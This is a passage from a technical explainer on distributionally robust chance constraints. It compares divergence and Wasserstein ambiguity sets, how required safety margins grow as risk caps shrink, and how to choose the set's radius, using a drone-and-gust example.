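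KL and chi-squared balls have a more serious gap. Both divergences are infinite unless P is absolutely continuous with respect to P̂, so an event with zero probability under the model's distribution P̂ has zero probability under every distribution in the ball, whatever the radius. This restriction applies only when the probability is exactly zero. With a KL radius of 0.01, an event with a probability of one in a trillion under P̂ can reach a probability of about 0.05%.

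This matters most when P̂ is the empirical distribution, which gives equal probability to each recorded observation and none to anything else. Suppose the planner has recorded 100 gusts. With any positive KL radius, the lowered cap is below 1%, so the margin must exceed every recorded gust. But a margin just above the largest one meets the cap at every radius, because P̂ gives stronger gusts no probability. If the gusts come from a continuous distribution, there is a 37% chance that the true probability of a gust stronger than all 100 is over 1%. Coverage then fails at every radius, because a continuous distribution is never absolutely continuous with respect to one on finitely many points. Chen and colleagues warn that the problem is worst with many random quantities and few observations.

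The same gap appears when a simulator leaves something out. If the drone's model includes no other aircraft, every distribution in the KL ball assigns zero probability to a collision with another aircraft.

With a total variation ball of radius δ, by contrast, an event that the model excludes can have a probability of up to δ. A set that limits KL(P̂‖P) instead of KL(P‖P̂) also allows such an event, with a probability of up to 1 − e^(−δ), which is just under 1% at a radius of 0.01. Planners need to check which definition of the total variation ball is used, however. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature on total variation uses a restricted ball that admits only absolutely continuous distributions, and these give excluded events zero probability.

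Jiang and Guan's solution is to replace the empirical distribution with a kernel density estimate, which spreads each observation into a small bump of probability. If the bumps are normal, every gust size has some probability under P̂, and distributions in the ball can give it more. With 100 recorded gusts and a KL radius of 0.01, the bump around the largest gust carries 1% of the probability, and the lowered cap allows about 16% of that bump to lie beyond the margin. If the other gusts are much smaller, the margin has to extend about one standard deviation of the bump beyond the largest recorded gust.

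A bump width of 0.3 metres adds 0.3 metres to the margin, and a width of 0.6 metres adds 0.6. The planner has no recorded gusts of that size to check the choice of width against. Smoothing also spreads probability only over quantities already in the model, so a model without other aircraft would still assign zero probability to hitting one.

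## What does a Wasserstein ball guarantee?

The divergences in the previous section ignore how close outcomes are to each other. If the drone's planner has recorded a gust of 2.30 metres but none of 2.31 or 50 metres, a KL ball around the data excludes both unrecorded gusts equally. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution you can get by moving the nominal distribution's probability a limited average distance. Some of these distributions therefore give probability to gusts that nobody has recorded, and they can give more to gusts close to recorded ones than to distant ones.

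### Probability as dirt to be moved

Kuhn and colleagues explain the distance with piles of dirt. One pile has the shape of P̂ and has to take the shape of P. Moving some dirt costs its amount times the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to do the whole job:

W(P, P̂) = inf over π of E[ ‖Z − Ẑ‖ ]

Here π is a transport plan, a joint distribution of two outcomes, Ẑ and Z, where Ẑ follows P̂ and Z follows P. It specifies how much probability moves from each value of Ẑ to each value of Z.

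Suppose every real gust pushes the drone 0.1 metres farther than its model predicts. All the probability has to move 0.1 metres, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 metres. Suppose instead that the model is right except on 0.5% of flights, when a squall pushes the drone 20 metres farther than predicted. Only that 0.5% of the probability has to move 20 metres, so the distance is again 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 metres.

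The Wasserstein ball of radius θ contains every distribution P whose distance from P̂ is at most θ. Chen and colleagues describe θ as a transport budget. Even within a small budget, a lot of probability can be moved a short distance, or a little can be moved a long distance.

### Which outcomes count as near

The planner has to choose a ground metric, which measures the distance between two outcomes. The choice is obvious for a single gust measured in metres, but most models contain quantities in different units.

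Suppose the drone's controls also respond with a random delay, and each second of delay carries the drone 5 metres towards the wall. Harm occurs when the gust plus 5 times the delay reaches the margin. Suppose one recorded flight ended 1 metre short of harm. If the planner uses ordinary straight-line distance and counts one second as equal to one metre, that flight is about 0.2 away from harm, because a slightly longer delay would have caused harm. If one second counts as 100 metres, the flight is about 1 away. The same θ then gives much less protection against errors in the delay.

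The general rule for a linear constraint has the same form. If harm occurs when a weighted total ξᵀx exceeds b, then the distance from a sample ξ̂ to harm is

max(b − ξ̂ᵀx, 0) / ‖x‖\*

where ‖x‖\* is the dual norm, the largest change in the total that a move of length 1 can cause.

One way to avoid arbitrary units is to measure each move relative to how much the quantities normally vary and how they vary together. *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* (2020) uses such a metric, the Mahalanobis norm, for some of its results. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) allows several transport costs, with a separate limit on each. A planner could then limit errors in gusts and errors in delays separately, without choosing how to convert seconds into metres.

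The metric also determines how much probability the ball allows for events that have zero probability under the model. Suppose the model includes the distance to the nearest other aircraft and always puts it at 100 metres. With a budget of 0.1, the ball contains distributions in which that aircraft hits the drone with probability 0.1%. But like smoothing, the ball can add such events only for quantities that are already in the model.

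### The worst-case distribution

When P̂ gives equal probability to N recorded samples, the worst distribution in the ball has a simple construction, which Chen and colleagues take from earlier work. For a given plan, the construction sorts the samples by their distance to the harm event, and those already harmful use none of the budget. It then moves the nearest safe sample to the closest harmful outcome, then the next nearest, until the budget runs out. It may move only part of the last sample's probability and leave the rest in place. Samples further away do not move.

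Each sample has probability 1/N, so the distances moved can total at most Nθ. If that is enough to put j whole samples in the harm event, including those already there, and a fraction p of the next sample's probability, the worst-case harm probability is (j + p)/N.

Suppose none of ten samples is harmful, and the three nearest to harm are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 metres from it. With θ = 0.1, the distances moved can total 1 metre. Moving the two nearest samples into harm uses 0.7 metres, and the remaining 0.3 metres is enough to move one third of the third sample's probability. The worst-case harm probability is therefore 2.33/10, or 23.3%.

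The worst-case distribution places each moved sample at the edge of the harm event, because moving it further would use up budget without adding any probability of harm. For the drone, this means gusts just strong enough to make it touch the wall. There is no reason to expect real gusts to cluster at that strength, so the worst case is as artificial as the two-point distributions in a moment set.

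### The transport-cost test

The planner does not need to construct this distribution to check a cap. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any positive θ, a plan satisfies the robust chance constraint exactly when

(1/N) × (sum of the εN smallest distances to harm) ≥ θ

If εN is not a whole number, the last sample is weighted by the fractional part of εN. The left-hand side is the smallest Wasserstein distance the empirical distribution must move to give the harm event a probability of ε. If it is at least θ, no distribution in the ball gives harm a probability above ε. If it is less than θ, more probability can be moved into the harm event without leaving the ball, so some distribution in the ball exceeds ε.

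With ten samples and a cap of 20%, only the two nearest samples count, and moving them takes a Wasserstein distance of (0.2 + 0.5)/10 = 0.07. The plan therefore passes with θ = 0.05, where its worst-case harm probability is 16%, and fails with θ = 0.1, where that probability is 23.3%.

The test does not work at θ = 0, where the ball contains only P̂. Suppose three of the ten samples are already harmful. The two nearest don't have to move at all, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and holds, although the harm probability is 30%. With any positive θ, the plan fails, as it should.

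In the previous section, a margin just above the largest of 100 recorded gusts met a 1% cap at every KL radius. For a Wasserstein ball of radius θ, the test depends only on the largest gust, whose distance to harm must be at least 100θ. A radius of 1 centimetre therefore requires a margin 1 metre beyond the largest gust.

### Near misses can change the ranking of plans

A divergence ball ranks plans by their harm probability under P̂, but a Wasserstein ball also accounts for how close the harmless samples come to harm. Suppose we have ten samples for each of two plans. The first plan has one harmful sample, and the other nine are 2 metres from harm. The second has no harmful samples, but five are only 0.2 metres from harm. The second plan has the lower estimated risk, at 0% against 10%, but with θ = 0.1 its worst-case harm probability is 50%, compared with 15% for the first.

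This helps only if the model predicts the near misses. In the two-route example, the model underestimates the gusts on route A, so it underestimates how often trajectories on that route come close to the wall. With balls of equal radius around the two nominal distributions, route A still needs the narrower margin, and the optimizer still picks route A.

### The link to CVaR

Dividing both sides of the test by ε shows that the ε fraction of samples nearest to harm must be at least θ/ε away from it on average. In the ten-sample example, the two nearest samples average 0.35 metres from harm. They pass the test for θ = 0.05, which requires an average of 0.25 metres, but fail it for θ = 0.1, which requires 0.5 metres.

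This is a condition on CVaR, the average loss in the worst ε fraction of cases, if the loss is minus the distance to harm. Xie (2018), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, writes it as

θ/ε + CVaR(−distance to harm) ≤ 0

where the CVaR is under P̂. All the uncertainty about the distribution is now in the single term θ/ε.

The distance in this formula is never negative, so a harmful sample counts as zero whether the gust would have pushed the drone 1 centimetre or 3 metres into the wall. A common approximation lets the distance go negative for harmful samples, which makes the problem convex but the constraint stricter. Suppose the two nearest of ten samples are a harmful one, 3 metres past the edge, and a safe one 0.5 metres away. The exact formula gives (0 + 0.5)/10 = 0.05, so the plan passes a 20% cap with θ = 0.05. The approximation gives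 (−3 + 0.5)/10 = −0.25, so the plan fails.

For the moment sets in the previous section, capping the worst-case CVaR of a linear constraint was the same as capping the worst-case harm probability. For a Wasserstein ball, capping the CVaR is stricter and gives the approximation above. *On Sequential Convex Approximations of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs* (Wang, Jiang and Shen, 2026) gives an example with five samples and a 50% cap in which the best plan has an objective value of about 1.1 and the approximation's best plan has one of about 3.4, where lower is better. The paper attributes the whole difference to the size of the violations. The approximation's advantage is that it limits how severe the worst cases are on average, while the exact constraint limits only their probability. A later section covers how planners compute each version.

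### Types 1, 2 and infinity

The distance defined above is the type 1 Wasserstein distance. Type p raises each distance to the power p before averaging and takes the p-th root at the end:

Wₚ(P, P̂) = ( inf over π of E[ ‖Z − Ẑ‖ᵖ ] )^(1/p)

Type 2 therefore penalizes long moves more heavily than short ones. The type infinity distance is the smallest r for which some transport plan moves no probability further than r, so only the longest move counts, no matter how little probability moves that far.

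Kuhn and colleagues prove that the type p Wasserstein distance between two distributions never decreases as p increases. At the same radius, the type infinity ball therefore lies inside the type 2 ball, which lies inside the type 1 ball.

*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros, 2018) extends the transport-cost test to every finite p and to constraints that need not be linear. The planner raises each distance to harm to the power p and compares the resulting transport cost with θᵖ. For type 2, the ten-sample plan has a transport cost of (0.04 + 0.25)/10 = 0.029, so it passes a 20% cap for any θ up to √0.029 ≈ 0.17, compared with 0.07 for type 1. For type infinity, the plan passes for any θ below 0.9, because each sample can move up to θ regardless of the others, and the cap allows the two nearest to become harmful.

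### Type infinity enlarges the harm event

For a type-infinity ball of radius θ, the worst-case probability of harm is at most the nominal probability of coming within θ of harm. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) base a safety filter for vehicles on this bound in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*. A later section covers the filter's results.

Let A be the harm event for some plan, and let A^θ contain every outcome within θ of A, including A itself. If P is in the ball, there is a transport plan that pairs each outcome Z under P with an outcome Ẑ under P̂ no more than θ away. Whenever Z is harmful, Ẑ is within θ of a harmful outcome, so it belongs to A^θ. The event "Z is in A" therefore cannot be more likely than the event "Ẑ is in A^θ", which means that

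P(A) ≤ P̂(A^θ)

This holds for every P in the ball, so it also holds for the supremum.

The bound is exact if every outcome in A^θ has a harmful outcome within θ, because moving each one to such an outcome gives a distribution in the ball that attains the bound. *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* proves that the robust chance constraint is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under P̂ in which each sample may first move by up to θ in the most harmful direction. A type infinity ball therefore enlarges the harm event without changing the cap, whereas a divergence ball lowers the cap. For the drone, the margin rises from 2.33 metres to 2.33 + θ metres.

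The planner may not be able to work out the enlarged event if the simulator is complicated. Cherenson and colleagues assume that each run produces a safety score, which is negative if harm occurs, and that moving the random inputs by a distance d changes the score by at most L times d. Every outcome within θ of harm then has a score of at most Lθ. The planner can therefore run the simulator under P̂ alone and count every run that scores at most Lθ as a failure.

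The type 1 ball also enlarges the harm event, but by a distance that depends on how much probability lies nearby. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) shows that, for a continuous P̂, the worst-case probability typically equals the nominal probability of coming within some distance w of harm. This w is the distance at which moving all the probability within w of the harm event into it uses exactly the budget. If little probability lies near the harm event, w can be far larger than θ.

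For the drone with a 1% cap, the strongest 1% of gusts under P̂ average about 2.67 metres. To guarantee the cap across the ball, their probability times their average distance from the wall must be at least θ. With θ = 0.1, that distance must be at least 10 metres, so the drone needs a margin of about 12.7 metres. With a type infinity ball of the same radius, it needs a margin of 2.43 metres.

### Many small errors or one rare large one

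Balls of different types but equal radius do not protect against the same errors, so these margins do not make type infinity the better choice. A fairer comparison gives each ball the smallest radius at which it contains the true distribution. The table does this for three errors in the drone's original model, which has a standard deviation of 1. Each entry is the margin in metres for a 1% cap, with the radius in brackets.

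| True distribution | Margin if the planner knew it | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every gust is 0.1 metres stronger | 2.4 | 12.7 (0.1) | 3.6 (0.1) | 2.4 (0.1) |
| A 20-metre squall hits 0.5% of flights | 2.6 | 12.7 (0.1) | 14.8 (1.2) | 19.8 (17.4) |
| The standard deviation is 1.5 | 3.5 | 42.6 (0.4) | 7.7 (0.5) | none (infinite) |

A type-infinity ball suits an error that shifts every outcome by a small, bounded amount, such as a sensor that reads slightly low. The robust constraint is then no stricter than the constraint under the true distribution. A type-1 ball is very conservative about the same error, because a radius large enough to move every gust 0.1 metres could instead move 1% of gusts 10 metres.

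The order reverses for the rare squall, which type 1 can include with a radius of 0.1 because so little probability moves. Type infinity needs a radius of 17.4 metres, and a ball that large also protects against a world in which every gust is 17.4 metres stronger.

A standard deviation of 1.5 multiplies every gust by 1.5, so the error grows with the gust without limit, and no type infinity ball of finite radius contains that distribution. A planner who expects errors of this kind would do better with type 2, although its margin is still more than twice what the true distribution requires. Type 1 and type 2 balls can also exclude the true distribution if its tails are more extreme. For example, a distribution with an infinite mean lies outside every type 1 ball around a normal distribution.

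A different transport cost can cover both small errors and rare large ones. Suppose moving probability by up to r is free and moving it any further costs 1 per unit of probability, whatever the distance. A budget of δ then allows every outcome to move by up to r and a fraction δ of the probability to go anywhere. Kuhn and colleagues derive a formula for this cost which implies that

P(A) ≤ P̂(A^r) + δ

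Setting r to zero gives the total variation ball. Using the same number for r and δ gives the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which Erdoğan and Iyengar used in 2006.

With r at 0.1 metres and δ at 0.5%, the drone needs a margin of about 2.68 metres. The set then contains both the distribution with slightly stronger gusts and the one with the squall, for which a type 1 ball required a margin of 12.7 metres. But the guarantee depends on the assumption that at most 0.5% of the probability is more than 0.1 metres out of place. If the standard deviation is really 1.5, that assumption is false, and the probability of harm with a 2.68-metre margin is about 3.7%.

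## How fast does the required caution grow as the permitted risk shrinks?

Most of the examples so far used a cap of 1%. For an irreversible harm, a planner may want a cap of one in a million, and sets that need similar margins at 1% can need very different margins at that cap. The table gives the drone's margin in metres when the model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

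| Ambiguity set | Margin at a 1% cap | Margin at a one-in-a-million cap | Growth for small ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model alone) | 2.33 | 4.75 | √(2 ln(1/ε)) |
| Type infinity Wasserstein, radius 0.01 | 2.34 | 4.76 | as for the model, plus θ |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.01 | 2.67 | 6.36 | 2√(ln(1/ε)) |
| Type 2 Wasserstein, radius 0.01 | 2.56 | 14.95 | θ/√ε |
| KL, radius 0.01 | 2.95 | 141 | √(2δ/ε) |
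| Known mean and variance | 9.95 | 1,000 | 1/√ε |
| Type 1 Wasserstein, radius 0.01 | 3.66 | 10,005 | θ/ε |
| Total variation, radius 0.005 | 2.58 | none | no margin once ε ≤ δ |

The table shows how quickly each margin grows as the risk cap falls. It cannot show which set is best, because the same radius does not represent the same amount of doubt in every set.

### Where the growth rates come from

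Under the normal model, the probability of a gust more than m standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−m²/2), so the margin m only about doubles when the permitted risk ε falls from 1% to one in a million. If only the mean and variance are known, the required margin is √((1−ε)/ε) standard deviations, or about 1/√ε when ε is small, so each hundredfold cut in ε multiplies the margin by about ten.

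For a type p Wasserstein ball, a distribution can exceed the cap by moving slightly more than a fraction ε of the probability into the harm event. Moving that fraction a distance D uses εDᵖ of a budget of θᵖ, so the furthest it can go is

D = θ / ε^(1/p)

The margin has to extend about D beyond the strongest gusts in the model. At a one-in-a-million cap, a radius θ of 0.01 metres makes D 10,000 metres for type 1 and 10 metres for type 2. For type infinity, D equals θ at every cap. Keeping D at 1 metre with type 1 at the one-in-a-million cap would require a radius of one micrometre.

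The KL ball lowers the cap from ε to ε′. When ε is small, ln(ε/ε′) ≈ 1 + δ/ε. With δ = 0.01 and a one-in-a-million cap, the right-hand side is about 10,001, and ε′ has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point. Setting m²/2 equal to δ/ε gives a margin m of about √(2δ/ε).

The chi-squared ball lowers the cap only to about ε²/δ, which here is one in ten billion. Its margin stays small because the ball leaves out distributions with much heavier tails, such as a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5. If that is the true distribution, a margin of 6.36 metres leaves a risk of about 11 in a million.

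Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, study this growth for a wide class of planning problems. They ask, for example, how much capacity an electricity distributor must add to cut its chance of a serious shortfall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. For the drone, the same reduction in risk increases the margin by 6% under the normal model, 41% with a known mean and variance, and 76% with the type 1 ball.

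The cost of the best plan provably grows at a rate set by the random quantity with the heaviest tail. Robust plans that use sets of distributions based on KL divergence, Wasserstein distance or moments can have exponentially higher costs. When tails are light, the ordinary cost depends on a power of ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted risk, while the robust cost depends on a power of 1/ε. The type-infinity Wasserstein ball avoids this increase in the drone example because it never moves any probability far.

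### When a large margin is right

These comparisons make the robust margins look wasteful because they assume that the gusts are normally distributed. If the gusts instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the tail is heavier. At a 1% cap, this distribution needs a margin of 2.62 metres, only slightly more than the normal distribution's 2.33. At a cap of one in a million, it needs about 60 metres, while the normal distribution needs 4.75. A drone with the 4.75-metre margin would hit the wall on 0.19% of flights, about 1,900 times the cap.

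A planner can rarely tell from data which tail is right. Deo and Murthy point out that a planner with N observations and no assumptions about the tail cannot reliably identify a plan whose risk is below 1/N. A plan whose risk is above the cap but below 1/N will fail less than once in the data on average, so it will often look perfectly safe. In their simulated supply network with 1,000 observations, plans based on the data alone missed every target stricter than 1% by a wide margin.

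The proposed way around this limit is to solve the problem at risk caps that the data can support and extrapolate the solutions to smaller caps. This requires the tail to follow the same pattern beyond the largest observation, which is the assumption most in doubt when the concern is a new kind of event.

### When no plan passes

Under a total variation ball of radius δ, the true probability of any possible harm can be up to δ higher than the model's estimate. If δ is greater than the permitted risk ε, every plan with a possible harmful outcome fails, however unlikely that outcome is under the model. If δ equals ε, a plan passes only if its harm probability under the model is exactly zero, because the lowered cap, which Heinlein and colleagues call the perturbed risk level, is then zero. For example, a planner who thinks the model could be wrong in any way about 1% of flights cannot also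 promise a one-in-a-million risk.

With other sets, lowering the risk cap can leave no acceptable plan. If airspace rules keep the drone within 20 metres of the wall, every set in the table allows some acceptable plan at a 1% cap, but the KL, moment, type 1 and total variation sets allow none at a cap of one in a million.

The system can then do nothing, switch to a fallback or accept a higher cap. A fallback such as landing immediately may be easier to model than the original plan, but it still has to pass a check against the same ambiguity set. Doing nothing also needs a check, because a drone that stops in mid-air is still exposed to the gusts.

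Suppose the drone is waiting to take off with a defibrillator for a patient who has a 10% chance of dying unless it arrives. If the harm event includes only collisions, staying on the ground carries no risk and always satisfies the chance constraint. If it includes the patient's death, staying on the ground carries a 10% risk, which is ten times a 1% cap.

When no option meets the cap, the planner can look for the one with the lowest worst-case probability of harm. That probability is the lowest cap that any option can meet. With a 20-metre margin and a known mean and variance, it is 1/(1 + 20²), or about 0.25%. If the patient survives whenever the drone arrives, flying is much safer than staying put.

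Raising the cap to 0.25% makes the accepted risk explicit. Shrinking the ambiguity set until some plan passes at one in a million would also get the drone airborne, but without new evidence about the wind, this only leaves the risk the same and hides it in the choice of set.

### Assumptions that reduce the margin

If no gust can exceed 12 metres, the planner can remove the distributions that allow stronger gusts, and a margin just above 12 metres is then enough whichever set of distributions it uses. With a known mean and variance, this cuts the margin at a permitted risk of one in a million from 1,000 metres to 12. It does not help at 1%, where the worst distribution contains no gust above 9.95 metres. The chance of a gust above 12 metres must also be no greater than the permitted risk. If such gusts occur on one flight in 100,000, the true risk is ten times the permitted one in a million.

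Bounds help more when many independent disturbances add up. Chen and colleagues list Hoeffding's inequality among the standard tools for such problems. Suppose the total push is the sum of 100 independent gusts, each with mean 0 and between −0.1 and 0.1 metres. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

P(total ≥ m) ≤ e^(−m²/2)

A margin of 3.03 metres is enough for a permitted risk of 1%, and 5.26 metres for one in a million, so the margin again grows as slowly as under the normal model. This depends on the gusts being independent. If a single weather front drives all 100 gusts, they could all push the same way and move the drone 10 metres.

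Assumptions about the distribution's shape reduce the margin, but it still grows as 1/√ε, because a distribution can have a single peak and a very long tail. Adding a single-peak condition to the moment set, as Kuhn and colleagues recommend, reduces the margin at a permitted risk of one in a million from 1,000 metres to 667, and adding symmetry as well reduces it to 471.

*Robust distortion riskmetrics under symmetry, unimodality, and Wasserstein constraints* (2026) combines these shape conditions with a limit on the type 2 Wasserstein distance. Combining conditions never requires a larger margin than any one of them alone, so in the drone example a type 2 radius of 0.01 would keep the margin at or below 14.95 metres.

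Knowing the distribution of each random quantity limits how fast the required caution grows, even if the planner doesn't know how the quantities depend on one another. Deo and Murthy prove that uncertainty about the dependence then increases the required caution by at most a constant factor. Suppose two gusts push the drone, and their effects add. Each effect is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the gusts are independent, the drone needs a margin of 3.29 metres at a permitted risk of 1% and 6.72 metres at one in a million. Allowing for every possible dependence raises these margins to 5.15 and 9.78 metres. The planner still has to know the tail of each gust's distribution out to one in a million.

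### Sets designed around the decision

A ball limits errors in every direction, including errors that would not make the plan any worse. *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2023) instead starts from a candidate decision x̄ and uses data to calculate a number α that the true expected cost of x̄ is unlikely to exceed. The ambiguity set contains every distribution under which the expected cost of x̄ is at most α. Because the set restricts only this expected cost, it can give a lower worst-case cost at the same level of confidence. The method assumes finitely many possible outcomes, and the candidate must not depend on the data used to calculate α.

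Their guarantee concerns expected cost, and the idea is less useful for a harm cap. If the cost is 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, the set contains every distribution with P(harm | x̄) ≤ α. For the drone, a candidate margin of 5 metres limits the probability of gusts above 5 metres but not the probability of gusts of 4.9 metres. A plan with a larger margin therefore has a harm probability of at most α, while a plan with a smaller margin has a worst-case harm probability of 100%. The planner can accept only the candidate plan or a more cautious one.

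*Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (Wu, Ning and Shi, 2025) keeps the Wasserstein ball but learns its ground metric. A matrix Λ stretches some directions and compresses others, so the distance between outcomes z and z′ becomes ‖Λ(z − z′)‖. The algorithm simulates the controller from many starting states and adjusts Λ to lower the average cost, subject to a limit on the CVaR of constraint violations.

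In a test on a simulated system with two state variables and ten recorded disturbance sequences, replacing the ordinary metric with the learned one cut the average cost by about 95%, from 862.8 to 46.24. The rate of constraint violations barely changed, from 8% to 7.8%, and stayed below the 10% target.

The coverage guarantee does not explain this gain. It assumes that the true distribution has light tails, and it requires multiplying the original radius by the largest factor by which Λ stretches any direction. For any Λ, the learned ball then contains the ordinary ball, which preserves coverage even though the algorithm chose Λ using the same data. The learned set is therefore at least as large as the ordinary one, and its constraint is at least as strict. The lower cost must come from something else, such as a smaller starting radius or worst cases that happen to favour policies with a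 better average. A planner who rescales the radius less could get a smaller set, but would need a separate argument for coverage.

### Expected cost grows more slowly

Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, derive a much milder growth rate, but for expected cost instead of a harm cap. In linear quadratic control, the system responds linearly to its inputs and disturbances, and the cost is a quadratic function of its states and inputs. They compare a controller that is robust over a type 2 ball with the best linear controller for the true distribution. If the radius θ is large enough for coverage, then

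robust controller's true cost ≤ best cost × [ 1 + 2θ(2σ̂ + θ)/σ² ]

Here σ̂² is the largest variance of the disturbances in any direction, estimated from the data, and σ² is the smallest true variance. The extra cost grows at most linearly in θ when θ is small and at most quadratically when θ is larger. If all these variances are 1, a radius θ of 0.01 adds at most 4% to the cost, a radius of 0.1 at most 42% and a radius of 1 at most 600%.

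The bound is mild because the expected quadratic cost depends on the distribution only through its variances and covariances, which change little within a small ball. The probability of a rare event can change far more. When the permitted risk is one in a million, the same radius of 0.01 more than triples the drone's margin, from 4.75 to 14.95 metres.

Even for expected cost, ensuring that the ball contains the true distribution takes a lot of data. The number of observations that Martin and Belgioioso's guarantee requires scales as the permitted extra cost raised to the power −d, where d is the number of random quantities. Their simulation has 14, so halving the permitted extra cost multiplies the required data by about 16,000. But in their simulations, the bound often held even when the ball did not contain the true distribution. With only 50 or 100 observations, a small radius lowered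 the true cost because it countered the optimizer's curse. With larger datasets, increasing the radius only raised the cost.

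## How should the size of the set be chosen?

The examples so far used a given radius, but in practice the planner has to choose one. The radius determines which model errors the guarantee covers and how much performance the planner gives up. The planner can calculate a radius from the amount of data, tune it by testing plans, or start from the performance they need and find the largest radius that allows it.

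### Coverage from data

Suppose the planner records N independent observations of d random quantities and centres a type 1 Wasserstein ball on them. The true distribution lies some distance from the recorded one, and that distance tends to shrink as N grows. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn give a radius θ at which the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β:

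θ = [ ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N) ]^(1/max(d, 2))

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The formula holds when N is at least ln(c₁/β)/c₂. The case d = 2 requires a slightly more complicated version.

With one random quantity, the radius falls as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times the data. With d random quantities, where d is more than two, the radius falls as N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times the data. That is 1,024 times for ten quantities and about a million times for twenty. Kuhn and colleagues explain that this rate is a fundamental limit, because even someone who knew the true distribution and could place N points anywhere could not, in general, approximate that distribution any faster.

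The guarantee also requires light tails. The average of exp(‖ξ‖ᵃ), where ξ is the vector of random quantities, must be finite for some exponent a greater than 1. Normal distributions and all bounded distributions meet this condition, but exponential distributions and the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution from the previous section do not. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on a and on the size of that average, so the planner needs a limit on how heavy the tails are before calculating the radius, and this limit can rarely be determined from data.

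Small caps require a huge amount of data, even for one quantity with a normal distribution. If the drone's gusts have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the distance between the distribution of N recorded gusts and the true distribution averages about 1.3/√N metres. With 10,000 gusts, the average distance is 1.3 centimetres, and a set with that radius adds about 1.6 metres to the margin at a 1% cap. At a cap of one in a million, keeping the addition near 1 metre would require a radius of about one micrometre, and therefore more than a trillion gusts.

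Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves consider the formula too conservative for practical use. The known constants make the ball larger than necessary, the worst-case cost can be a valid bound even when the ball does not contain the true distribution, and the formula does not use the values in the particular dataset.

One way to avoid the dimension problem is to cover only the mean and covariance. Kuhn and colleagues give a radius for these that falls as 1/√N in any dimension. But the resulting set contains every distribution with a permitted mean and covariance, so the drone again needs a margin of at least about 10 metres at a 1% cap.

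### Protecting the decision instead of the distribution

The set may not need to contain the true distribution. If the task is to predict the average gust, for example, any distribution with the right mean gives the right answer, even if its shape is wrong. Jose Blanchet and co-authors therefore look for the smallest ball that contains at least one distribution with the same best decision as the true one. Gao (2020) explains in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this allows a radius of order 1/√N, but only in the limit as N grows while the number of random quantities stays fixed.

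Gao proves a version for finite samples. With high probability, every decision in a chosen class has a true expected loss no greater than its worst-case expected loss over the ball, plus a remainder of order 1/N. Ignoring logarithms, the radius again falls as 1/√N. In the simplest version, it is

θ = √( τ (t + ln K) / N )

The constant τ describes how light the tails are, and the probability of failure is about e^(−t). K is the number of decisions needed to approximate every decision in the class to within 1/N. For a decision with k adjustable parameters, ln K grows roughly in proportion to k, so the amount of data needed now depends on how complex the decision is.

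This limitation is serious when the optimizer is strong. The drone's margin is a single parameter, but a neural network policy may have millions. Gao derives tighter bounds for some policy classes, including certain neural networks, but each bound requires a limit on the class. The guarantee does not apply if the optimizer finds a policy outside that class. Coverage, by contrast, protects every policy at once, as long as the policy does not change the distribution.

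Gao's theorem also requires a loss that changes gradually with the outcome, whereas harm jumps from 0 to 1 at the wall. The planner can replace this jump with a score that is 1 for any harmful gust and falls steadily to 0 for gusts that stop at least 1 metre short. The average score is never less than the harm probability, and the theorem bounds that average by the score's average over the recorded gusts plus θ and the remainder. For normal gusts with standard deviation 1 and 95% confidence, θ is at least √(6/N), so keeping θ below 1% takes at least 60,000 gusts, and keeping it below one in a million takes at least six trillion. A very small cap therefore still requires a very large sample, even though the faster rate avoids the need for more data when there are many random quantities.

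Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, define out-of-sample disappointment as the probability that the true expected cost of the chosen decision exceeds its predicted cost, which is the error the planner wants to avoid. They look for the least pessimistic method of turning data into predictions whose disappointment falls at an exponential rate r, roughly as e^(−rN), whatever the true distribution is.

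The unique answer is to take the worst case over a relative entropy ball, the set of all distributions P with KL(P̂‖P) ≤ r. This direction of the divergence lets P assign positive probability to events absent from the data. The radius r equals the chosen decay rate, and the ball need not contain the true distribution with any particular probability.

Setting e^(−rN) to 5% gives a radius of r ≈ 3/N, although the theorem describes large samples. If a plan caused no harm in N observations, its worst-case harm probability over the ball is then 1 − e^(−r), or about 3/N. With 300 observations, that is 1%.

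### Tuning by cross-validation

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping instead of using their formula. In cross-validation, the planner sets aside part of the data, uses the rest to compute a plan for each candidate radius, and tests the plans on the part set aside. The planner repeats this with other parts and keeps the radius whose plans perform best. In bootstrapping, the planner simulates new datasets by drawing repeatedly from the recorded observations.

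This works well for average cost, because every observation helps to estimate an average. When harm is rare, almost every observation is a safe flight, which adds little information about the probability of harm. If a plan has harm probability q, the chance of no harm in N independent trials is (1 − q)ᴺ. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/N, so N trials without harm show with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3/N. A thousand such trials support a cap of 0.3% on q, while a cap of one in a million requires about three million.

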